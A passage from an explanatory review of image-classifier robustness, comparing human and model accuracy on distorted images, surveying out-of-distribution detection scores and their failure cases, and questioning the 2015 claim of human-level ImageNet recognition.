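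They tested 58 vision models, from ResNets to large transformers, and 19 students. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in 2018, and then had two seconds to choose a category. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy. Together they gave 11,400 answers.

### Results on LAION-C

The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers that were first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, about 30 million for EVA-G and 38 million for EVA02-L, and then trained on ImageNet's labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are chat models. Random guessing would score about 6 percent.

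| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 28.0% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 18.8% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 21.2% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
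| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 7.0% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 23.4% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 19.9% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The gap varies by distortion. On Geometric Shapes, Stickers and Luminance Checkerboard, EVA-G averaged 77 percent and the best people 47 percent. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, EVA02-L averaged 63 percent and the best people 64 percent. The best person beat every model in the detailed results on Mosaic, by 4.4 points, and on Glitched, by an insignificant 0.5 points. People also beat all the models at the strongest level of Vertical Lines.

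The "best person" varies by distortion because each student saw only two of the six. About six people judged each distortion, at 300 pictures each, so differences of a few points between the best person and the best model mean little. A larger group would probably include someone better. The 30-point gap on the other distortions is much too large to be explained by the small group.

Li and colleagues suspect that when shapes or stickers hide nearly all of an object, some models identify it from the bits of background still visible, which people don't do. This would be useful in some applications, but it differs from recognizing a partly hidden object, and people and models still tend to make mistakes on different pictures.

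GPT-4o scored higher overall than the average person and about a point below the best people. Gemini 1.5 Pro also beat the average person overall, but it was well behind on Mosaic and Glitched. Both models had to answer with one of the 16 category names and guess if unsure. When GPT-4o misidentified a photo with stickers, it usually named something shown on a sticker. Both versions date from 2024, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced them.

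### Generalization or exposure

A high score on distorted photos can mean that a model copes with unfamiliar changes, or that its training included similar ones. Such training clearly has a large effect. In the 2018 experiment, networks that had failed on noise beat people after training on it. Li and colleagues trained a large transformer further on about 336,000 photos with the six LAION-C distortions, to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify. Its average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 57 to 88 percent, and its accuracy on the strongest version of Vertical Lines rose from 19 to 90 percent.

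It can also be hard to tell whether a model was exposed to similar distortions during training. AugMix, a training method that mixes several simple alterations of each photo, raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C accuracy to 48.3 percent without using the benchmark's own distortions. But Rusak and colleagues noted that one of its alterations, which reduces the number of colours, looks similar to JPEG compression, which is one of those distortions. Li and colleagues cite later work which found that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because their alterations resembled its distortions.

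It is less clear how unfamiliar the LAION-C distortions are to web-trained models. Li and colleagues report that models score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and that LAION-C's images are further from web images than ImageNet-C's are. The distances are about 70 and 40 on a standard measure of the difference between two collections' features.

Neither measurement isolates how new the pictures are to a model. A test can be hard because its pictures contain little information, and the team set the strongest levels so that either people or a mid-sized transformer would do no better than chance. Stronger distortion would probably also increase the distance between features, even if the model had trained on that kind of distortion. Some models have probably trained on similar pictures, since photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres online and the team based its Glitched effect on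 a publicly available program.

However, the best person still came first on Mosaic and Glitched, where the models should have their largest lead if such exposure were the main reason for their success. The models' large leads are on distortions with less obvious counterparts on the web. For Geometric Shapes and Stickers, part of the EVA models' advantage may come from learning to fill in hidden parts of images, which gave them practice with missing information even if the training images contained no stars or stickers. That explanation works less well for Luminance Checkerboard, where nothing is hidden. A CLIP model that OpenAI trained on images and captions, with further training on ImageNet, scored 98.6 percent on it.

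Web images don't seem to be essential for matching average human accuracy on these distortions either. A mid-sized transformer trained only on the full ImageNet collection and its 1,000-class subset averaged 47.1 percent on LAION-C, the same as the average person. Another transformer of about the same size, first trained on two billion web images, averaged 36.4 percent. The second model cut each picture into coarser patches, which may account for its lower score, so the comparison doesn't show that web images are unhelpful.

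The most likely explanation is that much of the improvement on ImageNet-C comes from exposure to similar distortions during training, and that the newer models also generalize better than ResNet-50 did. Measuring the two effects separately would require training two copies of the same model, one on all the images and one on only the images that don't resemble the test distortions.

People have also had practice with some distortions, such as fog, which is one of those in ImageNet-C. But Geirhos and colleagues thought it very unlikely that their participants had much experience with eidolon distortions, and those participants still recognized about twice as many of the objects as the networks did at intermediate strength. People, at least, don't seem to need practice with a distortion to perform well on it.

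## Methods for rejecting unfamiliar images

Unlike a badly distorted teapot, a boxing match or a square of static has no correct label among the 1,000 classes, so the best response is to give none. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector lets a classifier do this. It computes a score for each image and withholds the classifier's label if the score is too low. Most detectors base the score on something the classifier already computes, such as its confidence, so they work with existing networks.

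### How researchers measure a detector

A detector gives each image *x* a score *S*(*x*), which should be higher for familiar images, and rejects the image if the score is below a threshold τ. *In or Out?* follows the usual practice of setting τ so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar photos. With confidence as the score, this threshold was 0.38 for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. If the threshold were also 0.38 for Inception-v4, the detector would reject static, which that network labelled "kite" with a confidence of about 0.08. The boxing photo that it labelled "volleyball" with a confidence of 0.38 would be borderline.

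The false positive rate at 95 percent depends on this threshold, while AUROC compares scores without one. The same detector can look quite different on the two measures. Suppose three familiar photos score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar photo, the familiar photo scores higher in five, so AUROC is 0.83. But a threshold low enough to accept all three familiar photos also accepts one of the two unfamiliar ones, a false positive rate of 50 percent.

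### Confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which papers call the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, so logits of (12, 11, 10) and (2, 1, 0) both give a confidence of 0.67. The energy score keeps the level by taking the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

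The energy score is 12.41 for the first set of logits and 2.41 for the second. If clear photos tend to produce high logits and static tends to produce low ones, the energy score can separate them even when their confidence scores are the same.

Mahalanobis distance uses the feature vector *f* instead of the logits. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of the training photos in class *c*, and let Σ be the covariance matrix that describes how features vary around their class averages. The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of normal variation:

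$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (f-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and teapots average (6, 2). Images at (8, 2) and (6, 4) are both two units from that average. The first differs in the feature that varies more, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1. The second differs in the feature that varies less, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/0.25 = 16, and the detector is much more likely to reject it.

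The second feature has the same average for teapots and sharks, so it does little to help a classifier tell them apart. If the classifier ignores it, the image at (6, 4) gets the same confidence as an average teapot. Mahalanobis distance can therefore detect unusual feature values that have no effect on the label.

### Test sets that contained familiar objects

SSB-hard and SSB-easy are not the only test sets for detectors that contain many ImageNet objects. The team behind *In or Out?* inspected 400 random images from each of the common sets:

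| Test set | Contents | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes such as fields and lagoons | 59.5% |
| Species | Wildlife and fungi | 57.0% |
| Textures | Objects with distinctive patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Other ImageNet photos that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Photos that people had judged unfamiliar | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

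Some of the categories overlapped. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other photos happened to have an object from an ImageNet class in the background. One showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. The vision transformer confidently labeled the photo "orange", which the test counted as an error, while ResNet-50 labeled it "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a success.

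Familiar images in a test set meant to be unfamiliar can make a perfect detector look poor. If a detector accepted 95 percent of the familiar images in Species and rejected every unfamiliar one, its measured false positive rate would be about 54 percent. A real detector, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, had a false positive rate of 49.5 percent on the original set. Removing the familiar images lowered its rate to 16.3 percent and lowered the rate for a detector based on the same network's confidence from 66.2 to 40.7 percent. The original test had understated the difference between the two detectors by about a third.

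### Results on checked photographs

NINCO, the team's hand-checked replacement, has 64 unfamiliar classes and leaves out any image that might show even part of an ImageNet object. The table shows the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate, averaged over the 64 classes. Some of the networks trained on the full ImageNet collection before training on the usual 1,000 classes.

| Network | Trained on full ImageNet first | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis |
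|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Yes | 51.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 47.2% | 43.3% | 49.6% |
| BiT-m, a kind of ResNet-101 | Yes | 67.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B | No | 69.5% | 68.1% | 60.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 64.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 72.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% |

Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained ViT-B worked best of all the combinations tested, but on ResNet-50 it did worse than confidence. Energy helped on the three pretrained networks and did badly on the ConvNeXt without pretraining. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which training with cross-entropy loss doesn't constrain. This may be why it works on some networks and not on others.

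Even the best detector failed almost completely on some classes. It rejected all the sweet peas but accepted 98 percent of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often labelled "sea lion". It also accepted 84 percent of the doughnuts, often as bagels, and 69 percent of the plates of spaghetti bolognese, often as carbonara. The fur seal photos contain enough information to identify the animal, since a vision transformer with a class for fur seals labelled 92 percent of them correctly and only 6 percent as sea lions.

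NINCO's classes are varied and difficult by design, so averages across them don't predict how often a detector will fail in a particular application. For example, the classes include both fur seals and doughnuts, but a wildlife camera might record fur seals every day and never record a doughnut.

### Blank images and static

*In or Out?* also includes 17 tests with synthetic images, which should be easy to reject. Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 10 percent of them. The noise tests include uniform noise, Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.5, ImageNet photos with their pixels shuffled, and Rademacher noise, in which every colour value is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

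Other tests use plain colours, coloured stripes, or noise blurred into blotches. The table shows the percentage of images each detector accepted in five of the tests.

| Network and score | Black | White | Shades of grey | Rademacher noise | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained: confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
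| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained: confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 42.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, not pretrained: confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, not pretrained: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| BiT-m, pretrained: confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51.7 | 9.8 |
| BiT-m, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confidence alone rejected every black, white and grey image on these networks, while Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them on both ConvNeXts. The 400 black images differ only in size and file format, so the 100 percent figure in effect describes a single picture. That picture still matters because a covered lens or a broken camera can produce it.

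On BiT-m, however, Mahalanobis distance rejected noise better than confidence did. Confidence accepted 48.2 percent of the Gaussian noise images and 81 percent of the shuffled photos, while Mahalanobis distance accepted none of either. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, confidence accepted no Gaussian noise and 0.5 percent of the shuffled photos. Whether a confidence threshold rejects noise therefore depends on the network, as expected given how widely networks vary in their confidence on noise.

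The large number of features may explain why a detector based on Mahalanobis distance can accept a blank image. A normal photo differs slightly from its class average in every direction, and each direction adds about 1 to its squared distance. With 1,000 features, a typical teapot photo is at a squared distance of about 1,000 from the teapot average. A blank image has no details to push its features in a particular direction, so they could lie between the class averages, at a squared distance of only a few hundred. The detector would then score the blank image as more familiar than a real teapot photo. *In or Out?* doesn't test this explanation.

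Scores based on the angle between an image's feature vector and the class averages, ignoring length, were more dependable on synthetic images. They failed more than one test on 7 of 26 networks, while Mahalanobis distance did so on at least 21. On ResNet-50, an angle-based score also had the lowest NINCO error of the methods tested, but it still accepted 62.1 percent of the unfamiliar photos.

### Training on noise

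Another approach changes the classifier itself, so that its confidence becomes a better score. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, which were mostly soft blotches. For a noise image *z*, they added this term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{noise}}(z) = \max_k \log p_k(z)$$

They call this method CEDA. It pushes the network towards a uniform answer on noise.

A network could learn to give low confidence on typical noise while remaining confident on slightly different images. The second version, ACET, therefore looks for the worst case near each noise image:

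$$\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \leq 0.3} L_{\text{noise}}(u)$$

The search can change every colour value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the search takes 40 gradient steps to find an image *u* on which the network has high confidence, and the network then learns to lower its confidence on *u*. The tests used a stronger search with 200 steps. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

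| Images | Ordinary training | Noise (CEDA) | Worst-case noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photos | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimized for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

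CEDA and ACET both lowered the network's confidence on ordinary noise to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes. Only ACET, the worst-case version, also worked on optimized noise. Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.87 percent with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44 percent with ACET.

Learning to reject noise barely changed confidence on photos of unknown objects, such as CIFAR-100 images and classrooms, though confidence on house numbers fell sharply. ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, but its AUROC for telling them from normal photos was 0.512, about the same as guessing.

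The test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, and the optimized images stayed within the same distance of it as in training. The results therefore don't show that ACET would resist a search that can change an image without limit, like the ones that produced fooling images. The tests also used small images from datasets with at most 100 classes.

### Training on photographs of other things

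Outlier exposure replaces the noise with real images that belong to none of the classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write the added loss for an outlier *x′* as the cross-entropy between the network's answer and a uniform one:

$$L_{\text{out}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

Training penalizes confidence in any class when the image is an outlier. With ten classes, a prediction that gives each class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on such an image, while one that gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others has a loss of 4.15.

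Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, with photos from other classes as outliers. This made the network's confidence a better signal for detecting most of the unfamiliar image collections they tried, but not the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look very different from photographic outliers.

The training also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's own classes. The drop was more than 10 percent on photos of those classes that were distorted or came from other collections, which a classifier should label despite their unfamiliar appearance. Hein and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on ordinary test photos when they trained on noise, perhaps because blotches of noise are easy to tell from photos. When the outliers are real photos, a blurry photo of a dog may look more like them than like the clear photos of dogs in the training set.

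### Adding a class for everything else

Open-set recognition means labeling known classes accurately and rejecting everything else. The most direct method is to train an extra class on examples of "none of these". For AlexNet, an extra class for fooling images worked only against patterns like those it had trained on, and the same limitation appears with ordinary photos.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the reject class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A network learns a reject class from the features its examples share, and images of everything other than keyboards and porcupines share very few features.

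Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, adds a reject class without needing examples of it. It first finds the directions in which the features of training photos vary most. It then takes the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside those directions and uses its scaled length as the logit of the reject class. In the NINCO tests, ViM performed best for BiT-m, with a false positive rate of 40.7 percent. On the pretrained ViT-B its rate was 32.6 percent, but it accepted every white image.

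### What the scores actually measure

Li and colleagues argue that these problems have a common cause that better formulas won't remove. A classifier learns the differences between its own classes. A network trained to sort cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the picture contains features that separate the two, even if it looks like neither animal. Its training didn't require it to learn features that distinguish animals from airplanes.

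On this view, confidence measures how sure the network is about which known label to choose, while detection requires knowing whether any known label fits. Confidence can be low even for a familiar photo, because some ImageNet photos contain several listed objects and a network may reasonably split its probability among them. Scores based on logits had an AUROC of only about 0.6 for telling such photos from unfamiliar ones. Confidence can also be high for an unfamiliar image. When a small network trained on cars and trucks was shown dogs, it labelled them "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

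Feature distance has a similar weakness. The team trained a ResNet-18 to tell apart airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. To recognize cats, the network had only needed to tell them from vehicles, so features such as fur or a face may have been enough.

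One of the ImageNet examples is weaker. On the "striped" category of Textures, the scores did about as well as chance, and ResNet-50 was very confident on many of the images. But *In or Out?* reports that images in this category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so some of the confident answers may have been correct.

Bayes' rule shows why no single score can be best for every kind of unfamiliar image. If *p*(*x*) is the density of familiar images and *q*(*x*) that of unfamiliar ones, the probability that an image is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

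$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule treats larger numbers as less familiar and gives an AUROC of 0.92. Using the density of the familiar inputs, which also treats large negative numbers as unfamiliar, gives 0.85. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the density would still give 0.85, but the first rule would fall to 0.08. Knowing *q*, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, therefore helps, but a detector built for one *q* can fail badly on another. The density models covered earlier are also limited because even a perfect model of *p*(*x*) leaves *q*(*x*) unknown.

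Li and colleagues extend the argument to methods that average over uncertain weights. With more training data, the weights become more certain, but unfamiliar images don't become less common. They tested this on three classes, treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. As the training data grew, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network with fixed weights. These methods can lower confidence on inputs with extremely large values, but that doesn't make them good at recognizing unknown objects.

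### A detector that has seen the answers

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the scores. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the feature vectors of ImageNet photos from those of unfamiliar photos, then tested it on new photos from both groups. A real detector has no access to examples of the unfamiliar photos it will be given, so the oracle shows how well a detector could do if it were trained with such examples.

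Even with features from ViT-G/14, a very large DINOv2 transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on a difficult set called ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can separate two groups only with a flat boundary, and a more flexible classifier might do better with the same features. Earlier layers of the network may also contain information missing from the last one.

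The other part of the experiment is more convincing. The oracle did much better than the best practical score, so the features contained useful information that the scores did not use. The team then gave Mahalanobis distance an advantage by keeping only the 32 to 256 combinations of features that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap with the oracle.

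The useful feature combinations differed for each test set. In a small vision transformer, the combinations that improved detection on ImageNet-OOD made it worse on Textures and on wildlife photos. Nobody can tell in advance which features will matter, so Mahalanobis distance has to use all of them, and the irrelevant ones add noise to the distance.

### Newer networks and scores

Larger networks with more varied training do better, but they still accept many unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks and three test sets, Li and colleagues found an average false positive rate of 66.5 percent when confidence was used as the score. The table compares ResNet-50 with ViT-G/14, using either confidence or the largest raw logit as the score.

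| Network and score | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: confidence | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50: largest logit | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14: confidence | 56.2% | 48.0% |
| ViT-G/14: largest logit | 44.8% | 34.4% |

Some of the improvement from pretraining could come from exposure to the test classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of photos from the full ImageNet collection. Among 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, those pretrained on that collection did markedly better on ImageNet-OOD than others with similar accuracy. But exposure doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the NINCO tests, pretraining on full ImageNet did not help noticeably more with classes in the collection than with classes outside it.

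Other researchers continue to look for better ways to use the logits. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that familiar images tend to produce one high logit and many low ones, while unfamiliar images produce a flatter set. Their score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the largest logit and the others. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z'_1, z'_2, \ldots$, it is

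$$S_{\text{gap}}(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} (z'_1 - z'_j)$$

The sum covers only the top *N* logits because classes unrelated to the picture add noise. The method sets *N* using at most 100 familiar images and artificial unfamiliar ones, made by mixing the features of familiar images and adding noise.

LogitGap preserves differences between logits that softmax nearly erases. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both give a softmax confidence above 0.9999, but their LogitGap scores are 10 and 20. Unlike the energy score, LogitGap does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so (12, 11, 10) and (2, 1, 0) both score 1.5.

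Liang and colleagues report better detection than existing scores, both on CLIP and on classifiers trained in the usual way. Their test sets include NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. They also prove that, for *K* classes, LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than that of confidence if one first divides the logits by a temperature above 2(*K* − 1). For 1,000 classes, that threshold is 1,998, whereas ordinary softmax uses a temperature of 1. At such high temperatures, confidence ranks images in almost the same order as LogitGap does, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage over ordinary confidence.

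Detectors built on image generators have improved too, but DUO, the diffusion-based method from 2026, also did much better on some pairs of image datasets than on others.

### Using an imperfect detector

The objection that these scores measure the wrong thing matters less when the goal is to avoid wrong labels. If a system passes a familiar photo of a dog and a sofa to a person, it hasn't failed seriously, because label uncertainty is a reasonable basis for that decision. The objection matters most for confident mistakes, such as the doughnut labelled "bagel", because neither the classifier nor the detector gives any warning.

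A developer who knows what kinds of unfamiliar images to expect can also do much better than the average figures suggest. Li and colleagues accept that a reject class can work when its examples represent the images the system will meet, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. But they doubt that such examples exist for tasks like driving, where each surprise is different. A program can recognize a black frame without a neural network by checking whether all its pixels have the same value. This check would catch the images that Mahalanobis distance accepted on the ConvNeXts.

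Combining scores does not always improve detection. Li and colleagues put confidence and Mahalanobis distance on a common scale and added them. The combined score improved detection for some networks on Textures but showed no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or wildlife photos. One score can compensate for the other's errors only if the two fail on different images, and both fail when an unfamiliar object produces the same features as a familiar one.

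The usual measures also leave out how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 photos, of which 100 show unknown objects, and uses the best detector from the NINCO tests. At a false positive rate of 27.5 percent, it would catch about 72 of the 100, but it would also reject 5 percent of the 9,900 familiar photos, or 495. About seven out of every eight rejected photos would therefore be familiar ones. A stricter threshold would catch more unknown objects but reject even more familiar photos.

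## What these failures say about human-level image recognition

The claim that image classifiers reached human level in 2015 goes back to one person's error rate on 1,500 ImageNet photos. That score measured accuracy only on ImageNet photos, so a network can beat it and still label an image of static "doormat".

### The 2015 claim

To measure human accuracy, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed one test photo beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example photos for each class. The participant picked five labels, and the answer counted as correct if one of them matched ImageNet's label. Two people practised and then took the test.

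| | Practice photos | Test photos | Person's error | GoogLeNet's error on the same photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second person | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, scored worse than the first person and better than the second. Only the first person's score became the well-known human benchmark.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94 percent for six networks combined, and described this in its subtitle as surpassing human-level performance on ImageNet. That was 0.16 percentage points lower than the first person's error rate. But that person was tested on only 1,500 photos, so their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.0 to 6.2 percent, which makes the result a tie. Later that year, the ResNet group reported 3.57 percent, which was clearly better than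 that one person.

According to the 2015 paper, its result didn't show that machines are better than people at recognizing objects in general, and its networks still made mistakes on photos people find easy. For example, the correct label was missing from the networks' top five guesses for 38 percent of the "spotlight" photos.

People and networks also failed for different reasons. About two thirds of the first person's errors came from fine distinctions such as dog breeds, forgetting that a class existed, or having seen too few examples of it. The human score therefore depended heavily on how well someone had learned ImageNet's list of labels. GoogLeNet had more trouble than people with small or thin objects, photos with colour filters, and drawings, toys and statues.

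### Measuring again with five people

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with five people who had trained for much longer. The participants practised on 3,000 photos, wrote a guide to 431 of the classes, and could look at 100 example photos per class during the test. Each person labelled 2,000 photos, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer collection whose creators closely followed ImageNet's original procedure.

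People and networks gave one label per photo, and any correct label counted, even if ImageNet listed a different one. The best network had first trained on a billion Instagram images.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Five people, lowest to highest | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | 97.0–99.1% | 96.7–99.8% |

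On ImageNet, the best network's accuracy was within the range of the five people tested. On ImageNetV2, its accuracy fell by 5.9 points, to below that of all five people, while no person's accuracy changed by more than a point. All five people were also more accurate than the network on the 590 classes of inanimate objects. Most of their mistakes were on animals. Of the ten photos that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. By this measure the 2015 claim was premature, since the five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015.

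The five people were the study's own authors, and three of them had reviewed labels for the same photos at least six months earlier. That could have helped them, but the two who had never seen the photos also beat the best network on both sets, though one did so by only 0.2 points on ImageNet. All five worked slowly and carefully, taking a median of 26 seconds per photo, so their scores don't show what an untrained person can do at a glance.

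Networks have since improved. According to *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review of their remaining errors, the best ones scored above 97 percent on ImageNet photos with several accepted labels, about the same as the best person in 2020. Reviewers judged nearly half of the supposed mistakes to be valid answers, but 40 percent to be obviously wrong.

At this level of accuracy, errors in ImageNet's labels matter as much as errors by the networks. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation photos. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong and that 1,886 photos showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

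On photos with a single correct label, where ImageNet's original label was right, EVA-02, a transformer from 2023, scored 96.9 percent and GPT-5.4, a chat model from 2026, scored 80.9 percent. Where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 35.6 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1 percent. The mislabeled photos are harder for every model, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 did better than EVA-02 on them. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet's labels and had probably learned some of their regular mistakes, which raises its score on the original benchmark.

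### The argument from unfamiliar images

The argument against inferring human-level recognition from ImageNet has three steps:

1. ImageNet samples one kind of picture and gives credit only for labels on its list.
2. Recognizing images in general includes handling other kinds of picture and noticing when no label fits, as a person does by saying "this is static".
3. Equal scores on ImageNet therefore don't establish equal ability in general.

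The way ImageNet was built supports the first step. On those 1,886 photos, a network gets credit only for naming an object that isn't there, so the scoring can penalize a network for correctly identifying what is in the photo.

The second step depends on what someone needs from the system. A program that sorts photos of dogs by breed may never receive static. But "human-level image recognition" normally means more than sorting a fixed kind of photo, and a camera in a car or a hospital will sometimes have a covered lens or show an object nobody anticipated.

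The best network of 2020 matched people on ImageNet photos but fell behind them on ImageNetV2, a new set of photos collected by nearly the same procedure. If such a small change can put a network behind people, we can't assume that it matches them on unknown objects or static.

People and networks need to be compared separately on each kind of image. These failures don't imply that people are better on every other kind, and the best networks of 2025 matched or beat people on most of LAION-C's artificial distortions.

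### Unequal training

People and networks had different training. People never studied ImageNet's 1,000 labels, while networks trained on more than a thousand photos of most classes. This difference is a good reason to distrust the 5.1 percent figure, and it counts against the claim that networks had matched people. The second person in the original test, who had practised on only 100 photos, made nearly half of their errors by failing to consider the right class. The later group had much more practice and did better than the networks of 2015.

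The objection can also favour the machines, because most adults have seen fog, television static and blurred photos, while ResNet-50 was trained on mostly clean pictures. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that people have no finite training set, so there is no clear way to decide which images are out-of-distribution for a person.

"Human-level" usually describes what a finished system can do, and a network that never had the chance to learn about static can't recognize it. That lack of exposure would matter if the claim were that networks learn as well as people do from the same experience.

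### People who see faces in noise

People also find objects in noise. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin et al., 2026) cites experiments in which people who had been led to expect faces or letters reported them in about a third of pure-noise images. Naming an object in noise therefore doesn't by itself distinguish machines from people.

However, people reported seeing nothing in about two thirds of the images, even though the experimenters had encouraged them to expect something. VGG-16 labelled nearly all noise images "doormat" with no such prompting.

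Lin and colleagues found a loosely similar effect inside DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025). They fed the models white noise and compared the features of neighbouring patches. Neighbouring patches of noise are unrelated, but the strongest patterns in DINOv3's features formed smooth waves across the picture.

These patterns also affect results on ordinary photos. In one DINOv3 model, 2 percent of the feature directions accounted for 65 percent of the variation between patches. Reducing their influence let a standard method correctly locate an object in 68.1 percent of photos, up from 42.5 percent. But the waves don't depict anything and the models didn't name an object, so this is not much like a person seeing a face.

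Other ambiguous pictures mislead people more than machines. *Diamonds in the Sky* (2026) reports that even leading object detectors fail to find the animals that people see in clouds. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) ran a standard face detector on about 4,500 photos of things, such as electrical outlets, in which people see faces. It detected a face in about 1 percent of them.

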